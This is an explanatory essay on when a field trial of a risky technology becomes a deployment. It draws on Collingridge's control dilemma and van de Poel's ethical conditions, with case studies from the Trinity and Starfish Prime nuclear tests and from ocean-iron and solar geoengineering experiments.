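# The boundary between a small field trial and full deployment of a risky technology

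## Trials, deployments and why the difference matters

A field trial uses a technology outside the laboratory to produce knowledge, within limits on size, place or time that are set in advance. Drug companies, makers of automated cars, developers of genetically modified crops and governments with new welfare schemes all run field trials. When the technology is risky, supporters of a trial usually defend it by saying that it is small and contained and that they can stop it. The strength of this defence varies greatly between technologies, and two cases show why.

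In one case, doctors give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers. In another, a research team flies a balloon into the upper atmosphere and releases a few kilograms of reflective particles to see how they behave. The cases look alike because each is a small, early use of something that might one day affect millions of people, and each team can decide tomorrow not to continue.

But the doctors know the name of everyone they put at risk. Every volunteer has agreed to take part and can withdraw. The drug stays in the bodies of the people who took it. By the end, some of them will have taken as much as a patient would, so the doctors learn roughly what the drug would do to each person in general use. None of this is true of the balloon experiment. Wind spreads the particles, and nobody can gather them up again. Nobody could list the people underneath, let alone ask for their consent. Because there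 is only one atmosphere, the team cannot test the full dose on a small sample and can only release a minute fraction of it. A few kilograms would very probably hurt nobody, but for much the same reason the team would learn little about what millions of tonnes would do.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, attributes part of this contrast to who bears the risk. In medicine it is usually an individual, but other technologies may endanger everyone within reach, as a reactor meltdown does. Individual consent then stops working as a safeguard. The organisers may be unable to identify everyone affected, and even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to the others. The organisers may also have little to tell them, because it can be unknown what harms a new technology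 could cause, let alone how likely they are.

The balloon flight is part of research on solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. One form of it, stratospheric aerosol injection, places reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Researchers express the strength of such an intervention as a radiative forcing, a change in the Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Added greenhouse gases have a positive forcing and warm the planet. A forcing of −1 W/m², averaged over the globe, means that the Earth gains one watt less per square metre of its surface than it otherwise would, and it cools until the balance returns.

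Deployment is the use of a technology for its intended purpose, with no planned end. A pharmacy that sells a drug takes part in its deployment, and so would an aircraft crew that released particles into the air year after year to keep temperatures down. A de facto deployment is a use that its organisers call a trial even though it has the reach, purpose or permanence of a deployment. A company that supplied an experimental car to every customer who wanted one, charged the full price and set no end date would have deployed the car, even if the contract called it a trial.

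Scaling up means increasing exposure in steps, with each step depending on the results of the last. A firm that doubles its customers every month on a fixed timetable is not scaling up in this sense, because no result could change the next step.

The line between trials and deployments may not be sharp. Van de Poel regards any introduction of a new technology as a de facto social experiment, because surprises remain likely however hard people try to foresee the consequences. The blog essay *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) uses the example of the iPhone, which Steve Jobs presented in January 2007 without anyone asking for a trial of its social effects, whereas a new cancer drug would have needed about a decade of tests. Deployments do produce knowledge, but they produce it late and often by accident, while exposure keeps growing. In a trial, someone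 has set a limit on exposure in advance and someone is responsible for observing the effects.

A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. Van de Poel points out that engineers have more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear power stations, but relatively little of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Whether a trial has lasted long enough therefore depends on which effect one is worried about.

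### The control dilemma

The case for holding trials rests on a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid the harm a technology does, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Collingridge argued that they can seldom do both at once. Early in a technology's life, they could change it easily but do not know what to change. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Later, they know what to change, but changing it has become slow and expensive.

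Collingridge's own example, retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), was the motor car. In 1908 a manufacturer or a legislature could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Today the effects of cars are easy to find out, but their design and use are hard to change.

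Technologies become hard to change partly because they come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. Groups with an interest in keeping a technology also gather around it once it is in wide use, as the legal scholar Edward Parson describes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, draws a third mechanism from Collingridge's work, in which deployment creates the demand that seems to justify it. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build power stations to be on the safe side. Consumers then use more power because it is plentiful, and the forecast looks correct. The usual name for the state in which investment, habit or interests make a technology hard to withdraw is lock-in.

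Writers on artificial intelligence now routinely cite the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), for instance, repeats the observation that many risks of generative AI, which produces text and images, became clear only after companies had deployed it widely.

The record since 1980 shows that technology can be controlled, so the dilemma is not a law. Parson points to decades of success against pollution and other hazards in the industrial democracies. A new machine may do harm in familiar ways, because it burns fuel, uses known materials and leaves known wastes, and regulators can act on those without waiting to see how the machine develops. Control still often came late. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up. Parson adds that late control counts as success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature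 happens in the meantime.

He found the greatest difficulty where scientists first had to discover how the harm occurred. For example, chlorofluorocarbons were already in large-scale use when chemists worked out in the 1970s that these gases destroy the ozone layer. Such harms were also controlled, but more slowly and after more dispute.

In one group of Parson's cases, scientists raised the possibility that research itself might cause a catastrophe. This happened three times in about forty years: with the first experiments in recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms) in the early 1970s, with work to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible between mammals, and with new particle colliders. Almost nothing was known about the dangers, and experts disagreed over whether they were real. Yet control over the research was strong. Public bodies funded much of the work and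 could attach conditions, the researchers formed small, well-connected communities, and in the two biological cases the work paused while experts assessed the risk. No disaster followed, though Parson concedes that this may have been luck.

These cases were in laboratories, and a field trial takes place outside one. But a trial usually keeps much of what made them controllable, such as a funder, a protocol and a few people who can stop it. A deployment has customers and investors, and often no single person who could stop it. If that is right, society loses most of its power to change its mind when a trial becomes a deployment, so it matters a good deal whether anyone notices the change.

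### Small steps that can be corrected

One way to attack the dilemma is to improve prediction, so that people know more while change is still easy. The other is to keep change easy for longer. This second approach leads to field trials, and it goes back to two writers who were thinking about politics rather than technology.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that nobody can predict the course of a society. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he argued that what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will only find out tomorrow. Plans to remake a society all at once therefore rest on knowledge that the planners cannot have. The alternative is to reform on a small scale, in increments, and make corrections as experience comes in, according to the encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering*, which takes its title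 from Popper's phrase.

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, reached similar advice by considering how little an official can analyse. He imagined an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. In theory, the administrator should rank every relevant value and compare every possible policy, including the abolition of all prices and markets, which would be an enormous task. In practice, the administrator picks a simple goal, such as level prices, and ignores most of the rest. According to the entry *Incrementalism*, Lindblom called this method successive limited comparison, because it compares small departures from existing policy rather than all conceivable policies. He also wanted the people affected by a policy to take part, since their continual adjustments to one another help prevent the worst mistakes of central planning.

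Collingridge applied this to technology. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and that fixing it also costs little. Some technologies are built in ways that make correction difficult. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he identified: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He concluded that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in steps.

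Croy thought this programme undermined itself. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who cannot foresee the harm cannot tell how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody had the foresight or the means to monitor them. The mistakes may also be trivial, and when a problem is pressing, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be more reasonable. Croy argued that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer the correctable path to one chosen at random.

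The objection seems sound when nothing is known about a technology's effects, but people usually know something. Croy observed that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. The objection is also weaker against a field trial than against Collingridge's wider programme. An organiser can cap the number of people exposed without any forecast, and the cap limits even harms that nobody has thought of, provided the harms stay with those people. But the organiser still needs some prediction to decide what to measure, and a trial can run for years without detecting a harm that nobody is looking for.

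### Containment and scaling up

Van de Poel turned the idea of correctable steps into sixteen moral conditions. He compared three codes for experiments on humans, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their requirements to technologies whose risks are collective or unknown. Two of the conditions decide most disputes over field trials: "containment of risks as far as reasonably possible" and "consciously scaling up to avoid large-scale harm and to improve learning".

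Containment here means keeping the possible harms of a trial within limits set beforehand, such as limits on space, time or numbers. Van de Poel requires it only "as far as reasonably possible", because no one could promise that a technology whose harms are partly unknown will do no harm. This wording is sensible, but read literally it would let a team satisfy the condition with a trial that had almost no containment, as long as nothing better was possible. Van de Poel also presents his conditions as obligations that weightier reasons can override, and as a framework for argument, not a checklist. The condition therefore sets no minimum level of containment, and it cannot by itself rule a trial out.

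The condition on scaling up comes straight from Popper. An example with invented figures shows its appeal. Suppose that a device injures one user in a thousand and nobody suspects it. If the maker supplies a million people at once, the device injures about a thousand. Suppose instead that the maker supplies groups of a hundred, a thousand and ten thousand people in turn, and stops to check for injuries after each group. The chance of at least one injury is about one in ten in the first group and nearly two in three in the second. By the end of the third group an injury is almost certain, and even a maker who missed the earlier signs will have hurt about eleven people rather than a thousand.

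Scaling up in steps limits harm only if an injury appears before the next step and affects only the person who used the device. If the injury takes five years to appear and the steps are a year apart, a million people could have the device before the first user falls ill. If the injury can spread to people who never used the device, more people may be at risk than are in the first group. In either case the harm from a step is not contained, and the maker gains little safety from scaling up gradually.

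Containment also depends on scaling up in steps. To contain a trial, its organisers need some idea of how far its effects can travel and how long they last, and with a new technology much of the evidence for that comes from earlier, smaller steps. A trial that is contained and never scaled up is harmless, but it leaves people not knowing what wider use would bring. To learn more, somebody eventually has to loosen the limits, and each loosening makes the trial a little more like wider use.

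Anyone judging a proposed trial therefore needs answers to three questions. What counts as contained when effects can spread by wind, through offspring or over a network? What can a contained trial show about full-scale use if the limits that make it safe may also prevent the effect that matters? And what turns a trial into a deployment, given that the organisers may not announce the change or even notice it?

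## What it means for a trial to be contained

Organisers who call a trial contained are usually thinking of one limit, such as a fence, an end date or a list of volunteers. A trial can stay within that limit but exceed a more important one. At least six things need checking: the area the trial affects, how long its effects last, how many people it exposes, whether the technology multiplies or can be copied, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the organisers can withhold what they learn.

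Containment depends more on how long a trial's effects last than on how long the trial runs, and an end date in the protocol limits only the trial. For example, a pilot store for nuclear waste might fit in a single cavern, but the waste would outlast the pilot by thousands of years.

Other trials are short but involve many people. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a thesis on research in uncontrolled settings, gives the example of the A/B test, in which an online platform gives different users different versions of a service and compares how they behave. Such a test could end within an afternoon and still reach millions of people. Even the number of people involved can be hard to establish. Mollen points out that anyone who lives in or passes through a test area may become a research subject without knowing it. A firm that tests an automated car on a public street can count its cars and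 drivers, but it would be hard to count the pedestrians.

The number initially exposed also means little if the thing on trial can multiply. If doctors infect one volunteer with a contagious virus, that volunteer may infect others. Gene drives, which are genetic changes built to spread through wild populations, and AI models that anyone can copy raise the same difficulty. Most drugs do not multiply, but some can cause permanent harm, such as hearing loss, to the person who takes them.

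Knowledge can escape from a trial even when nothing else does. Suppose a laboratory makes a virus more infectious in a sealed room and then destroys every sample. Nobody falls ill, so there is no harm to undo, but if the method leaks, somebody else can repeat the work in a less secure laboratory. Keeping the trial secret prevents this, but it also means the organisers cannot warn the neighbours.

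### Small, reversible or unlikely

People often defend a trial as contained when they have shown only that it is small, reversible or unlikely to do harm. A small trial can be uncontained, as when a team releases a single organism that can reproduce by itself. A trial's small size limits harm only if the thing being tested doesn't spread or grow.

A trial can be reversible and still be very large. The operator of a navigation service with a hundred million users can switch off a faulty update in a minute, but by then the fault may have sent thousands of drivers the wrong way down a road and caused crashes. Switching off the update protects only the people the fault has not yet reached, and somebody has to notice the fault first.

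A low probability of harm is easy to mistake for containment, because both make a trial feel safe. A trial that will certainly kill one person and a trial with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in a city of a million have the same expected number of deaths, which is one. But the harm in the first trial is limited to that one death, while the second could kill the whole city. A low probability of harm may be a good reason to go ahead with a trial, but it doesn't limit how severe the harm would be if it happened.

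### Exposure and harm

Containing exposure means limiting who or what comes into contact with a technology, while containing harm means limiting the damage. If engineers released a harmless tracer gas in an underground railway to learn how smoke would travel, every passenger would breathe it unharmed, so the trial would contain harm without containing exposure. A drug trial with one volunteer contains exposure about as tightly as possible, but the drug may still kill the volunteer.

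Van de Poel writes of containing "risks" in his list of conditions and "harm" in his explanation of the list. A risk is a possible harm, so on either wording the condition concerns harm, and limiting exposure matters only as a means of limiting harm. However, he does not exclude any particular kind of harm. The Nuremberg Code, one of his models, requires experimenters to avoid death and disabling injury, but he thinks that with experimental technologies nobody can usually guarantee even that.

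Organisers can control exposure far more easily than harm, so they often cap exposure instead of limiting harm directly. Such a cap can be too strict or too lenient. It would count against the tracer gas, which hurts nobody, but allow the trial with one infected volunteer.

### When nobody can contain the harm

Van de Poel's condition is that a trial be contained "as far as reasonably possible". Some trials seem impossible to contain at all, and it is unclear what the condition requires of them.

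On one reading, the containment condition doesn't apply to organisers who can contain nothing, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Other conditions on van de Poel's list still apply. For example, the organisers must have no other reasonable way of gaining the knowledge, and a democratically legitimate body must approve the trial. But this reading has odd results. The condition would demand the most of drug companies, which can contain a good deal, and nothing of organisers testing the technologies that could do the most damage. Organisers could even avoid the condition by choosing a design that nobody could contain.

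On the other reading, a trial that cannot meet the condition must not take place. This rule guards against the worst cases, but it is too strict if it covers every uncontained effect, because it would forbid even the balloon flight with its few kilograms of particles. Its defenders could restrict it to serious harm, but they would then have to say how likely such harm must be before it counts, since people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any new technology. Van de Poel mentions "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed all the matter on the planet. He does not call it impossible, but he complains that such scenarios distract from more important problems.

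His text fits the first reading better, since it sets no minimum. But organisers can always contain the harm of a trial by not holding it, so containment is never strictly impossible. Whether it would be reasonable to give up the trial depends on how bad the harm could be, what people would learn from the trial and whether they could learn it another way. On this reading, the condition allows the balloon, and it requires anyone proposing a trial with potentially unlimited harm to provide good evidence that the harm cannot happen.

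This seems the most sensible way to read the phrase, but it requires somebody to weigh the possible harm against the benefit. Van de Poel deliberately avoided asking for this, because people seldom know enough about a new technology to do it.

### Trinity

On 16 July 1945, scientists from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. The bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026). *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) collects estimates of its power that range from about 18,000 to 21,000 tons of TNT.

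The physicist Edward Teller had raised the possibility that such a bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces this worry back to 1942. The heat might make atomic nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the planet, a harm that no choice of test site could have limited.

Teller and a colleague, Emil Konopinski, studied the problem. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain more energy from fusion than it lost. But part of the energy goes to electrons, which radiate it away, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a report that concluded the losses always exceed the gains. It dates the report to 1946, while Hackaday places it about six months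 before the test, so it is unclear how much of the argument had been written down by July 1945.

The physicists assumed the worst wherever they lacked data, which makes their conclusion stronger. They still wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later remembered more certainty. In a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, he recalled that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

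The calculation gave a reason to believe that the harm could not happen, but if it had been wrong, nothing would have limited the harm. The decision to go ahead was therefore only as good as the physics behind it. Even so, a potentially unlimited harm calls for this kind of evidence. An estimate of one chance in a million would have been a weaker defence, because it would have left the harm possible.

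Everybody expected fallout, the radioactive debris that the explosion would throw into the air. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) describes how the planners prepared for it. They chose an army bombing range far from most civilians, where it rarely rains. In May they rehearsed with about 100 tons of TNT threaded with a tube of radioactive liquid. The head of radiological safety estimated that 98% of the radioactive material went up into the sky, much more than anyone had predicted. The army assigned 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles to a possible evacuation. About three weeks before the test, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that in his opinion nobody outside the controlled area would be "measurably exposed".

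The Trinity planners tried to contain harm by spreading exposure. They hoped that good weather would scatter the debris thinly over a very wide area, because rain could bring a dangerous amount down on a small one. This method depends on small doses being nearly harmless and on the debris spreading evenly. The debris spread unevenly, and fallout came down on ranch land outside the site. Little of this spread was visible on the ground. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* reports measurements showing that the layer of sand melted into glass by the explosion reached only 300 metres from the centre. Los Alamos later reopened the question, and Reines reviewed the evidence in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* to help decide whether further tests would endanger American lives and property.

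The planners also had to contain knowledge of the test, which worked against the people nearby. They scheduled the explosion for four in the morning so that few people would see it. Carr describes two press releases they prepared in advance. One blamed an exploding ammunition dump. The other, for use in an evacuation, added that the dump had held gas shells. People living near the site could not decide to leave beforehand because nobody had told them of the danger. Secrecy was also one reason for holding the test. The test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, feared that if an untested bomb failed over enemy territory, the enemy might recover the plutonium. Meanwhile, spies at Los Alamos were breaching the secrecy.

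The laboratory ordered one literal container, a 214-ton steel vessel called Jumbo. If the nuclear reaction failed, Jumbo was to hold the blast of the conventional explosives so that the team could recover the plutonium. A successful nuclear explosion would most likely have vaporised it. The team fired the bomb outside Jumbo, on a separate tower. The test succeeded and produced fallout that Jumbo could not have contained.

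### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, near Johnston Island. The test, Starfish Prime, was a single event far above any town, but within hours electrons from it had formed a belt around the planet. The fragments of split atoms from a nuclear explosion give off fast electrons, and at such heights the Earth's magnetic field can trap them. The NASA physicist Hess explains in *The Man-Made Radiation Belts* that the trapped electrons spiral around the field lines, bounce back and forth along them about once a second, and drift eastwards around the Earth in about an hour. An observatory in Peru detected radio noise from the electrons six minutes after the explosion.

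The organisers had foreseen the kinds of effect the test would have but badly underestimated their size. The belt itself did not surprise Hess. In 1958 the United States had exploded three bombs over the South Atlantic, in the Argus series, to test whether the field would trap electrons, and it did. The Starfish belt was much more intense and reached further. Scientific American quotes a scientist who recalled a flow of electrons "a hundred times what was predicted". The bomb's electromagnetic pulse was also larger than expected and put out hundreds of streetlights in Hawaii, according to Discover's *The 50th Anniversary of Starfish Prime*.

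The count of damaged satellites depends largely on how strong the evidence of cause has to be. Wenaas (1978), in *Spacecraft Charging Effects on Satellites Following Starfish Event*, attributes the early loss of at least four to the belt, while Discover counts at least six and the National Space Society seven. The evidence is strong for two American satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, which stopped transmitting 24 and 36 days after the explosion as the electrons wore out their solar cells. Ariel, a joint British and American satellite, began to lose power within days. The Stimson Center's list also includes Injun 1 and Telstar 1. But Wenaas found no mention of solar cell damage in the reports on Injun 1, which worked until December, and judged that nobody had conclusively established why Telstar 1 failed.

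Estimates of how long the belt lasted vary too. Hess gives the electrons a mean life of about a year in the lower part of the belt and only a few days further out. National Geographic's *Why the US Once Set Off a Nuclear Bomb in Space* says the belt lingered for at least ten years. Both may be right. If the electrons decay at a steady rate with a mean life of one year, about one in 22,000 is left after a decade, and whether that still counts as a belt depends on the instrument used to measure it.

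Exposure was therefore worldwide and lasted for years, but the harm was modest. Some satellites survived because their power supplies could tolerate more damage. Hess calculated that three grams of shielding per square centimetre would cut the radiation dose a thousandfold, and reported that an astronaut who flew some months later received less radiation than some chest X-rays give. The harm also stayed small because, by luck, few satellites were in orbit in 1962. The same explosion today would expose thousands of satellites to its electrons.

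Judging containment by what was reasonable separates Starfish Prime from Argus, whose belt was thin and caused far less trouble. A condition that lapses whenever containment is impossible would not have applied to Starfish Prime, since nobody could have held the electrons in place, while one that forbids every trial that cannot be contained would have forbidden Argus as well. Hess wanted more high-altitude nuclear explosions for science, but small ones, whose electrons would soon disappear. He warned that large ones could produce a belt more than a thousand times as intense as the Starfish belt and close whole regions of space to astronauts for long periods. The organisers of Starfish Prime could not control the electrons after the explosion, but they could choose the bomb's size and the height at which it went off.

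## Criteria for telling an experiment from a deployment

Starfish Prime affected the whole planet, but it was plainly a test, because a single explosion is not routine use. Other activities are harder to classify. The criteria are usually an activity's physical size, its purpose, its expected effect, or whether its organisers have set an end point and a method of learning in advance. The hardest cases for all four criteria come from geoengineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate, which includes solar geoengineering and attempts to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

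### Physical size

Under a size criterion, an activity is an experiment if it stays within a stated limit on area, duration or the amount of material released, and a deployment if it exceeds that limit. An inspector can check this without guessing what anyone intends.

In 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, used size as a criterion. Their decision X/33, reprinted in CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis. Paragraph 8(w) makes an exception for "small scale scientific research studies" in a controlled setting. The researchers must need specific data, and the possible environmental effects must be assessed first.

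The paragraph gives no figure for "small scale". A footnote describes geoengineering as something done "on a large scale", so on one reading a small experiment isn't geoengineering and needs no exception. The German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2019) also concluded that the smallest experiments normally fall outside the decision, but its reason was that the decision covers only measures that can affect biodiversity.

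A dispute the year before had already shown that the word "small" settles little. In January 2009 the research ship Polarstern was crossing the South Atlantic with iron sulphate for LOHAFEX, an Indian and German experiment. According to Nature's *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (2009), the scientists planned to spread 20 tonnes of it over 300 square kilometres. Plankton in parts of the Southern Ocean lack iron. Adding it makes them bloom, and some of the carbon they take up may sink to the deep sea. In 2008 the convention's members had adopted an earlier decision on ocean fertilisation, which, as quoted by ETC Group (2024), exempted only small-scale studies "within coastal waters".

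WWF called the LOHAFEX experiment large-scale (ENN, *WWF opposes precarious ocean fertilization project*). ETC Group (2009), which campaigns against geoengineering, admitted that it was unclear whether 300 square kilometres, about the area of Tobago, counted as small. Germany's Federal Environment Ministry (2009) opposed the experiment without mentioning its size, objecting that the site was not in coastal waters and that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring. The research ministry suspended the experiment, obtained several environmental assessments and then let it go ahead. The scientists began on 27 January with 10 tonnes (Strong, Cullen and Chisholm, 2009, *Ocean Fertilization*).

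Whether LOHAFEX was small depends on the comparison. Strong and colleagues describe three earlier iron experiments with patches of 64 to 77 square kilometres, about a quarter of the area planned for LOHAFEX, but researchers designed some of the others to be larger. LOHAFEX was tiny compared with the Southern Ocean. Different measures of size can also give different answers. *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Parson and Keith, 2013) reports that a 2012 project off Haida Gwaii, a group of islands west of British Columbia, spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres. That is 33 times the area planned for LOHAFEX but only five times the weight of material, so a limit on concentration would have been easier for the larger project to meet.

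LOHAFEX would have counted as a deployment under a limit of 100 square kilometres. This seems wrong, since it was a single study meant mainly to find out how iron affects marine life.

### Purpose

One criterion is purpose. An activity is an experiment if its organisers carry it out to learn something, and a deployment if they carry it out for the benefit the technology is supposed to bring.

This seems to classify LOHAFEX correctly, but its purpose was also disputed. The director of the Alfred Wegener Institute, which sponsored it, said the institute opposed using iron to regulate the climate. The Federal Environment Ministry replied by citing an interview in which the project's head had predicted that objections to iron enrichment would be "swept aside" once people felt helpless about climate change. Both statements could be sincere, because a scientist can run an honest experiment and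 still expect somebody to use the result. Purposes can also drift without any single voyage marking the change. Strong and colleagues noticed that, as interest in fertilising the ocean for the climate grew after 1999, researchers who had written about "carbon export" increasingly wrote about "carbon sequestration", a term from climate policy.

Make Sunsets, an American company, sells "cooling credits" and in return releases reflective particles from balloons. Its customers pay for cooling and the company has set no end date, so judged by purpose this is a deployment. But the releases are far too small to cool the planet measurably. Purpose is therefore a poor criterion here if the aim is to identify activities that could change the climate. Researchers have not always treated the company as a deployer. p.j.irvine's post *List of SRM field tests* (2024), which collects past and planned tests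 of solar geoengineering, includes Make Sunsets alongside university projects.

A Haida village paid for the Haida Gwaii release, hoping to restore depleted salmon stocks and create carbon credits. Both are benefits, so the release was a deployment if judged by purpose, and the lack of adequate measurement supports that classification. It is less clear what was being deployed. The release could be classed as geoengineering because of the carbon credits or as fishery management because of the salmon, so the organisers could have escaped a rule against geoengineering by mentioning only the salmon. Parson and Keith oppose rules based on purpose partly because they are hard to enforce and reward people for hiding what they are doing. Such rules can also restrict a research flight that disturbs the air less than an ordinary airliner does.

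Even scientists' stated purposes can be misleading. Between 2008 and 2010, a team led by the Russian scientist Yuri Izrael released particles in the lower atmosphere. The team said it was studying stratospheric aerosol injection, but according to SRM360 the work bore little resemblance to that technique. The scientists who ran E-PEACE, a 2011 experiment on particles and clouds over the eastern Pacific, did not call it geoengineering, but Doughty notes that it had clear implications for marine cloud brightening (spraying salt particles into low clouds so that they reflect more sunlight).

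### Expected effect

Parson and Keith proposed sorting solar geoengineering by the radiative forcing it would cause, averaged over the globe and a full year. Keith, a Harvard professor, was himself preparing a stratospheric experiment. Their proposal has two illustrative thresholds. Above about 10⁻² W/m², scientists and governments would agree to a moratorium. Below about 10⁻⁶ W/m², research could proceed if it had scientific merit and obeyed existing environmental rules, and if the researchers announced their plans in a public registry and published the results.

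In a post on Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013), Parson explained that the upper figure is about a hundredth of the forcing that human activity already causes, and about the smallest change that could be detected by monitoring the climate for a decade or so. *Field experiments on solar geoengineering* (Keith, Duren and MacMartin, 2014) describes a possible test in which a million tonnes of sulphur a year would produce a forcing of 0.5 W/m². If the forcing is roughly proportional to the amount of sulphur, the upper threshold corresponds to about 20,000 tonnes a year and the lower one to about two.

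Judging by effect therefore also leads to the opposite error, classifying Make Sunsets, which sells cooling, as research. Anyone could sell up to two tonnes' worth of cooling every year, indefinitely, and remain in the zone meant for research. Parson and Keith could exclude such a seller because they require scientific merit, but the deciding criterion would then be merit rather than effect.

In *Geoengineering*, Clive Hamilton (2013), an Australian professor of public ethics, objected that small projects add up. He argued that a handful of projects, each below the threshold, could together create a constituency that wanted the technology and so make lock-in more likely. He wrote that this risk "cannot be measured" in watts per square metre. He also described the plan as self-regulation for small experiments, which is not quite fair, since Parson and Keith wanted governments to enforce the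 conditions. But he is right that the thresholds apply to one project at a time. The physical effects can add up as well, though it would take ten thousand projects at the lower threshold to reach the upper one.

A threshold on expected effect also depends on a forecast. The scientists behind Starfish Prime expected a much weaker belt of electrons than the test produced, so the threshold would have relied on an estimate that was much too low.

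### Between the two thresholds

The upper threshold is ten thousand times the lower one, and Parson and Keith proposed no rule for the range between them. They thought very small and very large interventions needed attention most urgently. They also expected mid-sized experiments to add little scientific value, so that few people would want to run them.

Within a year that expectation looked doubtful. At a workshop in March 2014, researchers sketched field experiments that scientists might propose if the usual rules for atmospheric research applied. In one, aircraft would spread about 500 tonnes of sulphur through a patch of stratosphere covering a million square kilometres, producing a local forcing of 0.2 W/m² for up to six months. Averaged over the Earth and a year, this comes to about 0.0002 W/m², which is two hundred times the lower threshold and a fiftieth of the upper one. Keith and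 colleagues added another experiment, in which ships would brighten clouds over 40,000 square kilometres for four periods of four weeks. By their figures, its average forcing would be between 0.001 and 0.002 W/m², also between the two thresholds, where no rule applies. They were not recommending either experiment, but both had a scientific purpose that a smaller one could not serve.

Redmond Roche, Hernandez-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments*, reject the division into small and large and instead sort experiments into three phases by the obstacles they face. They describe fourteen experiments that scientists might plausibly run. Six would put particles into the stratosphere, five would brighten clouds over the sea, and three would thin high clouds or clouds that mix ice and water. Near-phase experiments are technically feasible,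 and current rules would permit them. Intermediate ones are also feasible but would probably cross some regulatory threshold. Distant ones are plausible but would need comprehensive review and new forms of governance.

They reject the simple division into small and large mainly because many plausible experiments fall in an intermediate phase, where the scientific value is high and the rules are poorly developed. Someone with only two labels must either approve these experiments as small or block them as large. Two experiments of the same size may also need different treatment because they differ in materials, location and purpose.

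The phases depend on the law as well as on the experiment. The study focuses particularly on the European Union, where a stricter permit rule could move an experiment from near to intermediate without any change in its design. The typology should help officials decide how much scrutiny an experiment needs, but it does not define when an experiment becomes a deployment, and a distant-phase experiment might or might not be one.

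### An end and a method fixed in advance

Under the remaining criterion, an activity is an experiment if its organisers have decided, before they start, when it will stop, what they will measure and how they will use the measurements to answer a question. Otherwise it is a deployment, or at least not an experiment.

The typology partly relies on such a test. According to IPSL's *Gaining a better understanding of solar geoengineering experiments*, the typology does not count private releases as formal experiments if they lack peer-reviewed protocols, suitable instruments or transparent monitoring. Make Sunsets seems to fall into this group. The Haida Gwaii project also fails the test because it lacked adequate measurement, while LOHAFEX passes. So far, this criterion works better than the others.

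Defining an experiment by its hypothesis, method and end date works badly for the million-tonne test. Keith and colleagues call this a climate response test because it aims to change the climate enough for scientists to detect the change. It would last ten years and cost more than a billion dollars. It would count as an experiment under this definition, even though everyone on Earth would live in a deliberately altered climate while it ran. Keith and colleagues concede that such a test "may not be meaningfully distinct from a gradual deployment", and they mention another version that would build up slowly over several decades.

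A series of short tests can also continue for years, because an end date for each test does not set an end date for the series. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that researchers have been testing cloud brightening over the Great Barrier Reef since 2016, and that the project was still running in late 2025. Running this long does not make the project a deployment.

Make Sunsets counts as an experiment by size and expected effect but as a deployment by purpose and plan, while the climate response test is the reverse. The results differ because size and effect concern how much an activity can do, and purpose and plan concern whether anybody is set up to learn from it. An activity should qualify as an experiment on both counts to receive the lighter treatment given to research, and each of these cases qualifies on only one. If the criteria have to be ranked, a written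 plan is better evidence than a declared purpose because outsiders can check it, and expected effect is better than size because size matters mainly through its effects.

### Whether an arbitrary line matters

Using quantity to tell a trial from a deployment leads to what philosophers call a sorites paradox. If releasing one kilogram of sulphur is a trial, and adding one more kilogram never turns a trial into a deployment, as seems true, then releasing a million tonnes is also a trial. The name comes from the Greek word for a heap, because the same reasoning appears to prove that no number of grains of sand makes a heap.

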